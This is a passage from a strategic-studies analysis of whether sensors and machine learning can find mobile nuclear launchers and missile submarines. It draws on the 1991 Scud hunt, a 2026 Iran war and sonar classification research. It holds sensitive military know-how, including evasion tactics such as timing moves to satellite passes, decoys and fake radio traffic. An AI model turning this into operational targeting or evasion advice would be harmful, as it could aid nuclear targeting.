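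This calculation makes hiding look more effective than it is, because an attacker only needs to know where the launchers are when it strikes, and doesn't need to have tracked them without a break. Suppose that in each interval the searchers lose 2% of the launchers they are tracking and find 10% of the missing ones again. In the long run, they would know the positions of 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02), or 83%, of the launchers at any moment. Out of 20 launchers, about three would typically be missing, and the searchers would know the positions of all 20 only about 3% of the time.

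Failures are also likely to cluster. In heavy traffic, the software may switch to a neighbouring lorry and keep following it, which is worse than losing the launcher because the screen still shows an apparently good track. Tunnels break the assumption that a vehicle will be roughly where its speed suggests, because three lorries may go in and one come out an hour later, possibly at the other end. A launcher parked under trees or in a barn is both stationary and hidden, so both kinds of radar can lose it. Mountains hide whole valleys from a radar pointed at a shallow angle.

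Crews that know when the satellites pass can cause such breaks deliberately by timing their drives between shelters to fit the schedule. Bracken treats mobile missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve in response to each other, and this is one of the easier adaptations.

### How much of North Korea sensors could watch

Lieber and Press tried to quantify how well sensors could track mobile launchers. They imagined a US-led operation against a small force of North Korean nuclear missiles. In their scenario, the launchers stay in hardened shelters in peacetime and some disperse in a conflict. They used mapping software to work out which stretches of the country's roads the mountains would hide from each sensor.

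| Sensors | Share of roads in view | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Radar satellites, on one useful pass | 90% on average | Satellite passes within 1,500 km to the side |
| Four radar drones outside the country | 54% | 80 km from North Korean territory, 60,000 feet up, radar range of 240 km |
| Four stealth drones inside the country | 84% | Five minutes to reach the suspect vehicle, sensor range of 50 km |
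| Both groups of drones | 97% | As above |

In the best case, satellite passes would be 24 minutes apart. That requires the United States to receive data during the war from German, Italian, Japanese and Israeli satellites as well as its own, 20 in all. (With the rounded figure of 2.5 passes each, 20 satellites give an average gap of 29 minutes.) Including the allies' civilian radar satellites and all optical satellites, which Lieber and Press left out, would shorten the gaps further.

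Much of the 97% coverage is intermittent. Only the drones outside the country watch continuously, and they cover little more than half the roads. The stealth drones fly over to identify an object only after another sensor has detected it. A road counts as covered if a sensor would have a line of sight to a vehicle on it, whether or not anyone would recognise the vehicle as a launcher or link it to an earlier sighting. The satellites would show only that a moving vehicle was the size of a lorry.

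Lieber and Press assume, on thin evidence, that a satellite can detect moving lorries across a strip 150 kilometres wide. That width comes from a published test that tracked ships at sea, and one of the researchers told Lieber and Press privately that the technique should also work for lorries on land. They consider the figure conservative because intelligence satellites are presumably better than the civilian one in the test.

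They consider how North Korea might respond. Its crews could stay off the coastal roads that the outside drones can see, but this would confine them to the north-central part of the country and make the search there easier. They could also dash between shelters in the gaps between passes, but these gaps last 24 minutes or less, so a small delay would leave them exposed.

North Korea's missile force has grown since the calculation. The country now has more than 200 launchers for short- and medium-range missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, according to 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026). The road coverage would be the same, but four stealth drones would have far more suspect vehicles to check. Lieber and Press warn against applying their results directly to China or Russia, which are larger and have better air defences.

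The calculation also does not cover tracking. The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example*, a research proposal, said that nobody had comprehensively described whether a combination of sensors could follow targets over time and in all conditions.

### What small satellites change

Continuous radar coverage from space was long too expensive. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2007 Congressional Budget Office study of satellites for tracking mobile launchers. The most capable option in the study had 21 satellites, which would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build and about as much again to operate for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution 20–40% of the time. In moving-target mode, it could have observed fairly fast vehicles 40–67% of the time under the most optimistic assumptions. Imaging the area 75% of the time would have taken 88 satellites,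 with each additional one costing roughly $1 billion. Congress cancelled an early military programme of this kind because of the cost.

Companies now build small radar satellites for $5–15 million each, but Fetter and Sankaran note that each scans only about a hundredth as much ground per orbit as the larger satellites in the 2007 study. A hundred of the cheapest would therefore cost $0.5–1 billion and scan about as much as one of the larger ones. On these rough figures, the cost of scanning a square kilometre has fallen by half at best.

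By Lieber and Press's rule of 2.5 passes per satellite per day, a hundred satellites would pass over North Korea every six minutes on average. Such frequent passes are very useful for repeatedly checking known bases and tunnel entrances, but less useful for searching every road.

Fetter and Sankaran conclude that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently. They also think a capable opponent should be able to defeat tracking by these satellites with camouflage, concealment and deception, but its leaders may not trust those measures and may also build more weapons.

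Governments have kept adding satellites since. The US Air Force retired JSTARS in 2023, and the United States has been developing satellites to replace it. China launched more than 400 satellites in the two years before mid-2024, as part of an effort to use them for military surveillance and targeting. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The Final Frontier* (2025) describes Chinese advances in satellites, launch and ground equipment that are closing the gap with the United States. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence* argues that combining radar and optical satellites threatens the survival of mobile missiles, because a crew must hide from both kinds of sensor at once.

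The war in Ukraine has shown what commercial radar satellites can do, but mostly against easier targets. Bingen reports in *Extending the Battlespace to Space* that Ukrainian military intelligence credits ICEYE's satellites with data on Russian training grounds, camps and the disposition of forces. A camp stays in place between satellite passes, but following one lorry requires short gaps between passes and a radar that can pick out slow vehicles, and having many satellites does not guarantee either.

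### Models of Chinese launcher survival

Li asked what would happen if the United States already knew where China's launchers were. The model has about 20 DF-31 launchers and makes several assumptions in China's favour. The launchers are out and moving when the attack begins, and the road network around them is at least as dense as the national average. The attacking missiles come from submarines 4,000 kilometres away and take 14 minutes to arrive. At 40 km/h, a launcher could travel about 9 kilometres in that time, so it could be anywhere within an area of 270 square kilometres if it could move freely. The United States would need several warheads for each launcher, but Li found that it had enough to destroy all of them.

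The result depends on knowing where the launchers are at the start, and Li doubted that the United States would know this. The radar satellites then under discussion could not be relied on to track the launchers persistently if China took relatively simple countermeasures. Li concluded that neither country could be fully confident of an advantage.

Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, modelled three hypothetical cases of a whole nuclear exchange: a Soviet attack on China in 1984 and American attacks on China in 2000 and 2010. China's ability to retaliate was far from assured in any of them. Wu infers that Chinese leaders thought a chance of retaliation was enough for deterrence.

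The models therefore measure different things. Li takes the launchers' positions as known and tests whether they can drive out of danger in 14 minutes. Lieber and Press leave out the strike and ask how long a launcher could go unseen, while Wu asks whether any retaliation would follow. None of them estimates today's odds. Li's 20 launchers and Wu's latest case predate most of China's recent nuclear build-up, which helps China, and the small radar satellites, which help the United States.

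### Tracking Soviet missiles by radio

Most of the evidence that a state has tracked an opponent's nuclear launchers comes from the 1980s, when the main method was intercepting radio signals. The Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, a mobile missile, in 1985. In July of that year, a US presidential directive called for an urgent programme to attack mobile missiles. Long and Green found in a declassified history of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, that the programme had to enable US forces to destroy at least 50–75% of the Soviet mobile missiles.

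A launcher rarely travels alone. Long and Green describe a convoy with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a supply truck with a field kitchen and at least one security vehicle, whose crews may all communicate with each other and with headquarters. Satellites could triangulate a transmitter only to within several kilometres, but listening to the messages could give a more precise position. If a crew repeatedly reported being at "Location XYZ", and analysts worked out from other intelligence which clearing that was, they would know where the launcher was the next time the crew reported being there, without having to follow it.

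How well this worked is still secret. Censors completely blacked out the two pages on mobile missiles in the NSA history. A Russian officer, citing Western press reports, wrote that intercepted radio signals had revealed the positions of the rail-mobile SS-24. The intelligence historian Matthew Aid also believes that the NSA intercepted the SS-24's communications. For the road-mobile SS-25, Long and Green argue only that the same methods would probably have worked.

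The United States also tried to build a stealth drone that could loiter over Soviet territory and watch the launchers continuously. The project was extremely expensive, and the government cancelled it after the Cold War ended. A descendant, the RQ-170, became public in 2009 and has flown undetected over Pakistan and Iran, although one crashed in Iran in 2011.

Long and Green make a good case that analysts were wrong to think mobile missiles couldn't be tracked. But even meeting the official goal would have left a quarter to half of the force intact, and they take no position on whether a US first strike would have worked. Fetter and Sankaran add that crews could evade radio tracking by using landlines, lasers or very short transmissions, and that generative AI could produce convincing fake traffic for hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one.

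### What machine learning adds

Machine learning reduces the time it takes to find a launcher in a radar image. If analysts need 30 minutes, the launcher may be 20 kilometres away when they report it, somewhere in an area of 1,260 square kilometres. If software finds it in two minutes, the area is less than 6 square kilometres. The difference could decide whether a drone finds the launcher. But if the next satellite comes 24 minutes after the first, the area will have grown to 800 square kilometres by then, however quickly the software analysed the first image.

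Software can also decide where to look next, which engineers call cueing. A low-resolution radar scanning a wide area may show hundreds of lorries, and a program can rank them and send a drone or a high-resolution radar to the most suspicious. It can also schedule an observation just before a launcher reaches a junction or tunnel, where sensors are most likely to lose it. Good cueing makes better use of limited sensors, but it still needs a satellite overhead or a drone within reach.

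Machine learning helps with linking in the same limited way. A network that compares vehicles well can repair some breaks in a track, and it can compare radar images with radio intercepts much faster than a team of analysts. *AI and ISR*, a forum post on military surveillance, argues that finding launchers increasingly takes only enough computing power and sensors. Computing power is now the easier of the two to get. If three similar lorries enter a tunnel and one leaves while nobody is watching, the images may contain nothing that shows which one it was. A vibration sensor hidden near the exit could at least record that a heavy vehicle had left, and when. Long and Green describe sensors small enough to disguise as rocks, but someone has to place them beforehand.

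Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, write that machine learning could "in principle" help states locate and track launchers, but they caution that a disarming strike needs this information in real time. A program could save time by predicting where a lost launcher has gone. If it had learned from years of exercises which roads and clearings the crews use, it could shrink the search area before the next look. Its predictions would depend on crews behaving in war as they do in exercises, however, and Fetter and Sankaran expect that states may not practise their full set of countermeasures in peacetime. Crews could have wartime hiding places that they have never used before.

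## What the launcher hunts in Iraq and Iran showed

The best public evidence of how launcher crews and their pursuers behave in war comes from two hunts for launchers with conventional warheads, in Iraq in 1991 and in Iran in 2026. In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew almost 2,500 sorties (flights by a single aircraft), but investigators could not later confirm that these had destroyed any mobile launchers. The attackers did better in Iran, where satellite photographs show wrecked launchers, but published estimates of what share of the launchers survived range from a fifth to three-quarters.

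### The Scud hunt of 1991

Iraq began firing Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, at Israel and Saudi Arabia in the first days of the Gulf War. The missiles were too inaccurate to matter much militarily. But the US-led coalition feared that Israel would strike back and that Arab members would then leave, so stopping the launches became urgent.

Nobody had planned a search for mobile launchers, although it was known that they were hard to find. The pseudonymous blogger secretaryrofdefenserock, in *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, describes a pre-war flight test of the same types of aircraft that later hunted the Scuds. Even with exact coordinates, the crews had less than a 50% chance of finding a launcher. If its missile was lying flat, the launcher was "virtually impossible to find".

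According to the RAND study *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* (Rosenau, 2001), the coalition bombed the fixed launch sites at the start of the war, but Iraq had already dispersed its mobile launchers and fired only from those. Crews hid the launchers in gullies, culverts and road underpasses, disguised supply vehicles as civilian buses and set out realistic decoys, some made in East Germany. They had also cut the time needed to set up and fire a Scud to under 30 minutes, compared with up to 90 for Soviet crews.

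Aircrews therefore circled over areas called "kill boxes", hoping to hit a launcher after the flash of a launch revealed it. They saw a launcher or a launch on 42 occasions, but could locate the target well enough to release weapons on only eight. Commandos also searched the western desert, an area of about 75,000 square kilometres. When they found something, aircraft took at least 50 minutes to bomb it, and in that time a launcher could drive 33 kilometres at 40 km/h.

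Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* gives the total effort as 2,493 sorties. By secretaryrofdefenserock's count, about 1,500 of these were strikes on Iraq's missile forces, including fixed sites and storage bunkers. The other 1,000 or so were patrols that went out to attack mobile launchers but bombed other targets instead.

Aircrews and commandos reported destroying about 100 mobile launchers, almost three times the intelligence estimate of Iraq's total. The US Air Force's survey attributed most of these claims to decoys and tanker lorries. It found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any launchers, though it did not rule out that they had destroyed a few.

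UN inspectors later found 19 launchers in Iraq by one account and 10 by another. Rosenau suspects that the higher figure includes loose components. The Pentagon later decided that the pre-war estimate of 36 launchers was probably too low, so subtracting either figure from it would not reliably show how many Iraq lost.

Defenders of the hunt pointed instead to the launch rate, which fell from 4.7 missiles a day in the first week to 1.5 a day over the rest of the war. Rosenau notes that launches increased again in the final week. After the first week, Iraq also fired at Israel about as often as at the Arab states, although commandos were working only in the western area, from which it fired at Israel. This is evidence that the commandos did not reduce the launches, but the air patrols covered both launch areas and may have slowed the crews down. The Air Force survey attributed the decline to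 such disruption.

### Tunnels, dispersal and bulldozers in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 with far better equipment than the coalition had in 1991. US forces used the Maven Smart System, a program that combines intelligence from many sources and proposes targets (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). Within two weeks the attackers had destroyed as much as 80% of Iran's air defences, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026). Their control of the air was extensive but incomplete, and Iran shot down an American F-15E fighter in early April (Middle East Eye, *Iran still maintains half its missile launchers and drones, US assessment finds*, 2026).

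Iran had spent decades building dozens of underground missile bases. The bases protected launchers from most bombs, but their entrances, roads and surface buildings were visible in satellite photographs, and the American and Israeli militaries had been mapping them for years. In a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima, the analyst Sam Lair called this a basic flaw in the design, because a launcher in a known tunnel is no longer mobile.

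Surveillance aircraft circled over some of the bases, and jets or armed drones attacked when a launcher came out. Near Shiraz, satellite images from the first days show several launchers destroyed in a canyon just outside a tunnel, before they had fired. At Isfahan, a launcher was driving past a fresh crater, apparently left by a bomb that had missed it. A day later there were signs that heavy bombs had hit the tunnel entrances.

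Iran had moved some launchers out of the bases before the war began. It also let local commanders decide when to fire, so that killing senior leaders would not stop the launches. US intelligence sources told Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues that crews fired and drove away, which made them hard to track (*US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*).

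The attackers mostly sealed the tunnels because they could not destroy them. Officials told The New York Times that the Pentagon had few bombs that could penetrate so deep and wanted to keep some for a possible war with North Korea or China (*U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer). Aircraft bombed the entrances and cratered the roads outside. An investigation by the research group Bellingcat, cited by secretaryrofdefenserock, found that US forces also mined roads leading out of suspected missile bases. Israeli crews tried to hit launchers inside the tunnels with what The Jerusalem Post called a "needle threading" technique, but bad weather and a shortage of available aircraft could delay their response to a launch.

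Iran used bulldozers and dump trucks to dig out its bombed bases. Crews dug during the fighting, although the attackers often bombed their machines, and their work allowed Iran to keep firing. They dug much faster after the ceasefire in early April. By late May they had cleared 50 of the 69 bombed entrances at 18 bases and filled almost all the road craters, according to a CNN analysis of satellite images reported by GDN Online.

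Aircrews in Iraq usually couldn't find or recognise a launcher, whereas the attackers in Iran knew where many launchers were but couldn't get a bomb to them. Better recognition would not have solved the problem in Iran.

### How the Iranian estimates changed

On 6 March the Israeli military estimated that the attacks had put more than 60% of Iran's launchers out of action, Shoval (2026) reported. Five days later its chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, put the figure at about two-thirds, according to *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses* (Vilches Arguello, 2026). The figure was 60% in two Western assessments that week. The underlying numbers came from an Israeli official cited in the Institute for the Study of War's *The War in Iran* (2026), who said Israel had destroyed or disabled 260–290 of an estimated 410–440 launchers.

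US intelligence was less optimistic in early April. Britzky and colleagues reported its assessment that about half the launchers were still intact after five weeks of bombing, while Israeli officials thought that only 20–25% were operational. The Pentagon called the report "completely wrong".

US estimates of what had survived then rose. On 7 May, news reports described an assessment that Iran still had about 75% of its pre-war mobile launchers and had repaired damaged missiles, as Israel National News summarised it. On 12 May, the New York Times put the figure at about 70%. By then Iran had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, and about 90% of its underground missile facilities were at least partly working again.

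The table below applies these shares to a pre-war force of 425 launchers, the middle of the Israeli range. The counts are only illustrative, because the US agencies may have started from a different total.

| Estimate (2026) | Share left | Launchers left, out of 425 | Treatment of buried launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli, 11 March | about one-third | 140 | probably counted as lost |
| Israeli, early April | 20–25% | 85–105 | counted as lost |
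| US, early April | about half | 210 | possibly counted as left |
| US, May | 70–75% | 300–320 | not made public |

Later estimates count missiles, which are easier to replace than launchers. In November US officials put Iran's stock at 1,500–2,500 missiles, against an Israeli pre-war estimate of up to 2,500. The officials had low confidence in their figure because missiles are hard to track, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026). *Has Iran’s surviving missile arsenal changed Trump’s war calculations?* (Stephen N R, 2026) reports that an unnamed Western official thought Iran had at least 1,700 missiles and might be building 50 a month.

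These numbers do not measure how many missiles survived the spring strikes, because Iran has also built new ones. It may have received others from Russia, as another Western official claimed in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce missiles despite US-Israeli strikes*. The White House rejected that official's assessment and insisted that the campaign had destroyed Iran's missiles and factories.

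### Why the counts disagree

Much of the gap in April comes from how each country defined a surviving launcher. Israel did not count launchers that were buried or cut off in tunnels, but the US total may have included them. A launcher behind a collapsed entrance cannot fire immediately but may be able to a month later. If the definition were the only difference, about 105–125 of the 425 launchers in the illustrative force would have been buried but intact.

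Digging out buried launchers cannot easily explain why the US figure then rose from half to 70–75%. If the April estimate already included every buried launcher, reopening the tunnels would not raise it, and the increase would have to come from another 90–110 launchers that analysts had counted as lost. Crews may have repaired some of these, and others may never have been hit. The April figure may also have left out some buried launchers, or the agencies may have used different pre-war totals. Iran could have built new launchers, but its own commanders had said that these were harder to add than missiles. The public reports do not show which of these explanations are correct.

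Any estimate of the percentage of launchers destroyed depends on the pre-war total. Suppose the attackers destroyed 280 launchers out of a believed total of 425, or 66%. If analysts then discovered that there had been 560 launchers, the success rate would fall to 50%. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of the Iranian military, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* that such estimates could be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information".

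Attackers also miscount what they hit. From several kilometres up, a freshly destroyed vehicle can look like an intact one, so pilots may strike it again and report two kills. In 1991, Iraqi troops parked working vehicles beside wrecks to make them look destroyed. In 1999, NATO claimed to have destroyed about a third of Serbia's armoured vehicles in Kosovo. secretaryrofdefenserock recounts that NATO's own inspectors later found fewer than 20 destroyed tanks, a similar number of guns and fewer than ten armoured personnel carriers.

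Launch rates seem to avoid this problem, because anyone under fire can count incoming missiles. US Central Command reported that Iranian missile launches had fallen by 86% in the first four days. The Institute for the Study of War treated the decline as compelling evidence that the campaign was working. JINSA, a Washington think tank, forecast during the war that Iran could lose its ability to fire medium-range missiles at Israel within days to a week. Iran kept firing, at a much lower rate, until the ceasefire.

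A crew may stop firing because its launcher is wrecked or buried, or because it is waiting for the aircraft overhead to leave. According to The Express Tribune, the analyst Ankit Panda thought it quite possible that Iran was firing less to preserve its launchers and relying more on drones. The Institute for the Study of War doubted that Iran was deliberately saving missiles, because its damaged command system could hardly have organised such a plan. The May estimates fit Panda's view of the launchers better, but they cannot show whether crews were holding back or stuck underground. In 1991 Iraq's launches also fell, by two-thirds after the first week, although no kill from the air was confirmed.

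### How much AI contributed

Public evidence does not show how much AI contributed to the hunt in Iran. According to Klare, US officials credited Maven and other tools with sorting data in seconds and proposing new targets within minutes. The published figures do not separate launchers that software found from those that analysts or pilots found, or give the number of false alarms.

Comparing the war with 1991 does not help much either, because the attackers now had better satellites and long-endurance drones, and had spent years working out where the bases were. Iran's tunnels also forced launchers out through known exits, where a drone crew could have waited and caught some of them without any AI. As secretaryrofdefenserock points out, no public source gives the number of sorties or bombs that went to the launcher hunt, so a high survival rate could mean either that the hunt failed or that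 it was small.

To measure AI's effect, researchers would need records of when each launcher first appeared in the data, when software or a person flagged it and what happened next. They would also need similar records from searches without the software. The militaries may have some of these records but have published none.

### What follows for nuclear forces

Iran was in several ways an easier place to hunt launchers than Russia or China would be. It had no nuclear weapons, so the attackers could search for weeks without risking nuclear retaliation. Most of its air defences were gone, so slow drones could circle over the tunnel exits. In Russia or China, an attacker would first have to destroy much stronger defences, which would give the launcher crews plenty of warning.

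Iranian crews also had to keep firing to have any effect on the war, and each launch revealed a position. A nuclear crew may need to fire only once and can stay hidden until then. A disarming strike has to leave almost no usable launchers, but even with all these advantages, the attackers left Iran with 20–25% of its launchers ready to use after five weeks, by the lowest published estimate.

But a prepared nuclear attack would have advantages that the attackers in Iran lacked. Iran had time to move launchers out of its bases before the war, whereas a surprise attack could catch most of a mobile force still in its bases. Nuclear warheads can destroy a launcher without a direct hit, and they could crush many tunnels that conventional bombs only sealed. Iran's crews also had weeks to dig, make repairs and learn the attackers' habits, but a nuclear attacker would plan to finish within an hour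 or so, too quickly for such measures to help.

A crew that digs its launcher out of a blocked tunnel three weeks after a nuclear attack can still retaliate, unless the attacker keeps watching the entrance and strikes again. Counting buried launchers the way Israel did would therefore make a disarming strike look more successful than it was.

The percentages from Iran therefore cannot be applied to other countries. Even if 70% of Iran's launchers survived conventional bombing, a surprise nuclear attack on China might leave a far smaller share intact, or a larger one because China's launchers are harder to find.

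North Korea falls somewhere between the two cases. It has nuclear weapons and many tunnels, but its air defences are weaker than Russia's or China's. Roblin, in *The Pentagon Learned the Hard Way That Scud Missile Hunting Wasn’t Easy*, argues that its launchers could probably survive the opening days of a war, while acknowledging how much sensors and drones have improved since 1991. An attacker could try to seal the tunnels on the first day, as in Iran, but would also have to be sure that no nuclear-armed launcher was already outside. In Iran, some launchers had apparently left their bases before the bombing began.

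## Finding missile submarines at sea

A missile submarine on patrol is harder to find than a launcher on land because seawater blocks most of the signals that satellites and aircraft use. Searchers have to rely mainly on sound, and submarines have become much quieter since the Cold War. Machine learning can help pick out faint sounds, but it is usually less accurate for ships and waters that were not in its training data. Searchers have a much better chance if they find a submarine as it leaves port and then follow it.

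### Why searchers listen

Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radar waves within centimetres. Blue-green light goes deeper, but even in clear water very little of it returns from much below a hundred metres. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second and can cross hundreds of kilometres of ocean.

Passive sonar detects the noise of a submarine's machinery, its propeller and the water flowing past its hull. It uses hydrophones (underwater microphones), often in long rows called arrays, which can be used to find the direction of a sound. Active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo. An echo that returns after four seconds comes from an object 3 kilometres away, since the sound travels there and back.

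Active sonar warns the submarine, which can hear the pulse from much further away than the searcher can hear the echo. Army Recognition's *UK unveils Atlantic Bastion undersea shield as Russian activity rises* describes one remedy, multistatic sonar, in which one vessel transmits and others listen. The submarine then knows where the transmitter is but not where the listeners are.

### How a submarine's noise sets the range

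Engineers estimate whether passive sonar will detect a submarine with the sonar equation. Its terms are in decibels, and every 10 decibels is a tenfold change in power:

signal excess = source level − transmission loss − (noise level − array gain) − detection threshold

Source level is how loud the submarine is one metre away, and transmission loss is how much the sound weakens on its way to the array. Noise level is the background sound from waves, shipping and sea life. Array gain is the improvement from combining the array's hydrophones, which favours sound from one direction over noise from other directions. The detection threshold is how far the signal must stand out from the remaining noise for an operator or a program to recognise it reliably. Signal excess is the amount by which the signal exceeds that threshold, and detection is likely when it is above zero.

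Suppose the source level is 140 decibels, the noise 70, the array gain 20 and the threshold 10. These values are invented, because navies keep the real ones secret. The sound can then lose 140 − 70 + 20 − 10 = 80 decibels and still be detectable. If it spreads equally in all directions, the loss at a distance of r metres is 20 log₁₀ r, which reaches 80 decibels at 10 kilometres. In some deep water, a layer traps the sound so it spreads only sideways and weakens more slowly.

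| Source level | Loss the array can tolerate | Range if sound spreads in all directions | Range if a layer traps the sound after 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 decibels | 80 decibels | 10 km | 100 km |
| 130 decibels | 70 decibels | 3.2 km | 10 km |
| 120 decibels | 60 decibels | 1 km | 1 km |

Making a submarine 20 decibels quieter cuts its detection range from 10 kilometres to 1, or from 100 kilometres to 1 if a layer of water traps the sound. The area that one array can watch shrinks by a factor of 100 in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

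Machine learning mostly helps by lowering the detection threshold. If better software could recognise a signal 3 decibels weaker, the detection range would grow by 41% where sound spreads in all directions, and the area covered would double. But making the submarine 20 decibels quieter would cancel more than six such improvements.

### How the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines

The long ranges in the last column help explain the US Navy's success in the Cold War. Sound is fast in warm surface water, slows as the water gets colder with depth, and speeds up again as the pressure rises. It bends towards the depth where it is slowest and stays near it, in a layer called the deep sound channel. The United States laid hydrophones on the seabed to exploit this channel. This network, called the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), could detect Soviet submarines hundreds of miles away, as Long and Green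 recount in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*.

Geography also helped, because the first Soviet missile submarines carried short-range missiles and most had to sail between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to come within range of the United States. SOSUS gave a rough position, and aircraft or an American attack submarine then searched that area. The attack submarine would follow its target, sometimes for the whole patrol. If it lost contact, SOSUS and the aircraft could often find the target again. American submarines followed so closely that in 1970 alone they collided with Soviet ones at least three times.

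Finding Soviet missile submarines became harder in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union introduced the Delta class. Its missiles could reach the United States from waters near home, where the Soviet fleet could protect the submarines. Strategists call such areas bastions. The water there was also too shallow for the deep sound channel, so even the fairly loud Deltas were inaudible at long range. The US Navy responded with ships towing very long arrays and with temporary hydrophone networks it could lay near the bastions. Its attack submarines could also pick up a Delta as it left port.

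Besides tracking Soviet submarines by sound, the United States reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables under the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, and learned the timing and tactics of patrols. Intelligence centres combined both sources into a daily report on the location of Soviet submarines. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that the navy could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and "know exactly where they were", in port or at sea.

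Jeremiah's account is a commander's recollection, and most of the records that could confirm it are still secret. Long and Green conclude only that many in the navy felt able to target "a substantial portion" of the Soviet missile submarines. Even so, the record undermines the common assumption that a submarine is safe once it leaves port. It is weaker evidence about today's quieter submarines, because the early successes depended on loud targets that had to pass through a known gap.

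### What machine learning does with the sound

Software usually turns a recording into a picture called a spectrogram. It cuts the sound into short windows, measures the energy at each frequency in each window, and sets the results side by side, with time along one axis and frequency along the other. A neural network can then process the spectrogram much as it would a photograph.

Rotating machinery produces narrow lines at steady frequencies in the spectrum of a vessel's underwater noise. Analysts have long used these lines to work out how fast the propeller shaft is turning, but the lines move when the vessel changes speed, and the Doppler effect shifts them when the vessel approaches or recedes. Tyagi (2026) notes in *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* that such shifts easily cause errors in methods that match a recording against stored lines.

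The network also has to reject everything else that makes noise. Biologists have the reverse problem when they listen for whales and have to reject the noise of ships. *Efficient Passive Acoustic Monitoring of Killer Whales* (2026) describes a whale detector whose false alarms rose sharply when it was used in Puget Sound, near Seattle. Most came from background noise such as the hum of ships' propellers, so the team retrained part of the network with local recordings.

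### How well networks recognise ships

In most published tests, a network has to identify a ship's type from a few seconds of sound. Scores of 99% are common but often misleading. Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*, scored 99% on ShipsEar, a collection of about three hours of Spanish recordings. They could not rule out that clips from the same recordings were in both the training and test sets. They then used DeepShip, which has 47 hours of sound from 265 ships off western Canada, and kept all clips from each recording in the same set. Their best F1 score on DeepShip, a measure that combines precision and recall, was 0.72 out of 1. They also rebuilt a network with a published accuracy of 95% on DeepShip and got 62%.

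In *UniqueShip*, Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) directly measured the effect of having the same ships in the training and test data. Their collection has 2,460 hours of noise from 4,218 vessels, and the main test was to classify each clip as a cargo ship, passenger ship, tanker, tug or no ship. With the best type of input, a network was 82.6% accurate when they split the clips at random, but 66.5% accurate when every ship in the test was new to it. It had partly learned to recognise individual ships instead of types. On an older collection, VTUAD, removing the overlap cut accuracy from 82–89% to 35–42%.

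Doubling the hours of sound recorded from the same ships added only about 1 percentage point, whereas doubling the number of ships added about 2.5. This is a problem for training a detector for missile submarines, because the United States has only about 14 of them and Russia about 16.

Detectors also perform worse in new waters. In *When Big Data Becomes a Curse*, Spadon, Renaud and Aravindan (2026) analysed 908,072 recordings from 20 stations off Atlantic Canada and tested a ship detector on 54,507 of them. They measured how often it ranked a recording with a ship nearby above one without. Guessing would score 0.5. The detector scored 0.661 when its training set included recordings from the same stations, and 0.612 at stations left out of training. Both scores are poor, partly because "nearby" meant within 50 kilometres, whether or not the ship was audible, and because the detector received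 only five summary numbers for each recording.

The share of recordings with a ship nearby ranged from 0.5% at one deployment to 99.8% at another. An alert threshold that works well in a busy strait could therefore produce mostly false alarms in a quiet sea, where ships are rare. The same base-rate problem affects launcher detectors.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals*. They took a network trained on 300,000 hours of human speech, trained it further on the Canadian ships, and tested it on Spanish passenger ships without retraining. It correctly classified 80% of five-second clips and 97% of full recordings (29 of 30), compared with 53–70% for older networks. But 30 recordings is a small sample, and all were of passenger ships, so a network biased towards the label "passenger" would also have scored well. The result suggests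 that general training on sound helps in new waters, but a test with several types of ship would be more convincing.

To follow a particular submarine, searchers have to recognise it again after losing contact. Cao, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *ONCship*, collected 4,521 hours of recordings. For vessels in the training data, their networks' first guess was right about 53% of the time, and the right vessel was among the top five guesses about 69% of the time. Tyagi set a harder test, using 40 ships that were not in the training data. The program had one or more earlier recordings of each ship for comparison, and its best match was right 25% of the time. An automated version of the traditional line-matching method did equally well, and combining the two raised the figure to 35%. Tyagi concludes that such a program can give an analyst a shortlist but should not identify a vessel by itself.

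These experiments differ from a submarine hunt in two ways. Many of the recordings are of surface ships within 2 kilometres of a hydrophone, and these ships are much louder than a submarine on patrol. Most of the labels come from radio beacons that ships use to broadcast their identity, which a submerged submarine does not do. Navies have secret recordings of submarines, so their detectors may be better than the public ones. But even navies have few submarines to learn from and cannot record them in every sea.

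### Magnetism, wakes and satellites

Submarines leave traces other than sound. The Conversation's *Progress in detection tech could render submarines useless by the 2050s* lists changes in the water's physical, chemical and biological state, a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field, and radiation from nuclear-powered boats. The threat from each depends on how far away a sensor can detect it.

Aircraft have used magnetic detection since the Second World War, but only at ranges of several hundred metres to about a kilometre. That is enough to confirm a submarine's position after sonar has found it. The magnetic signal weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor has to be 1,000 times as sensitive to reach ten times as far. Quantum sensors may be much more sensitive, but magnetic noise from waves, rocks and the aircraft itself would still limit them.

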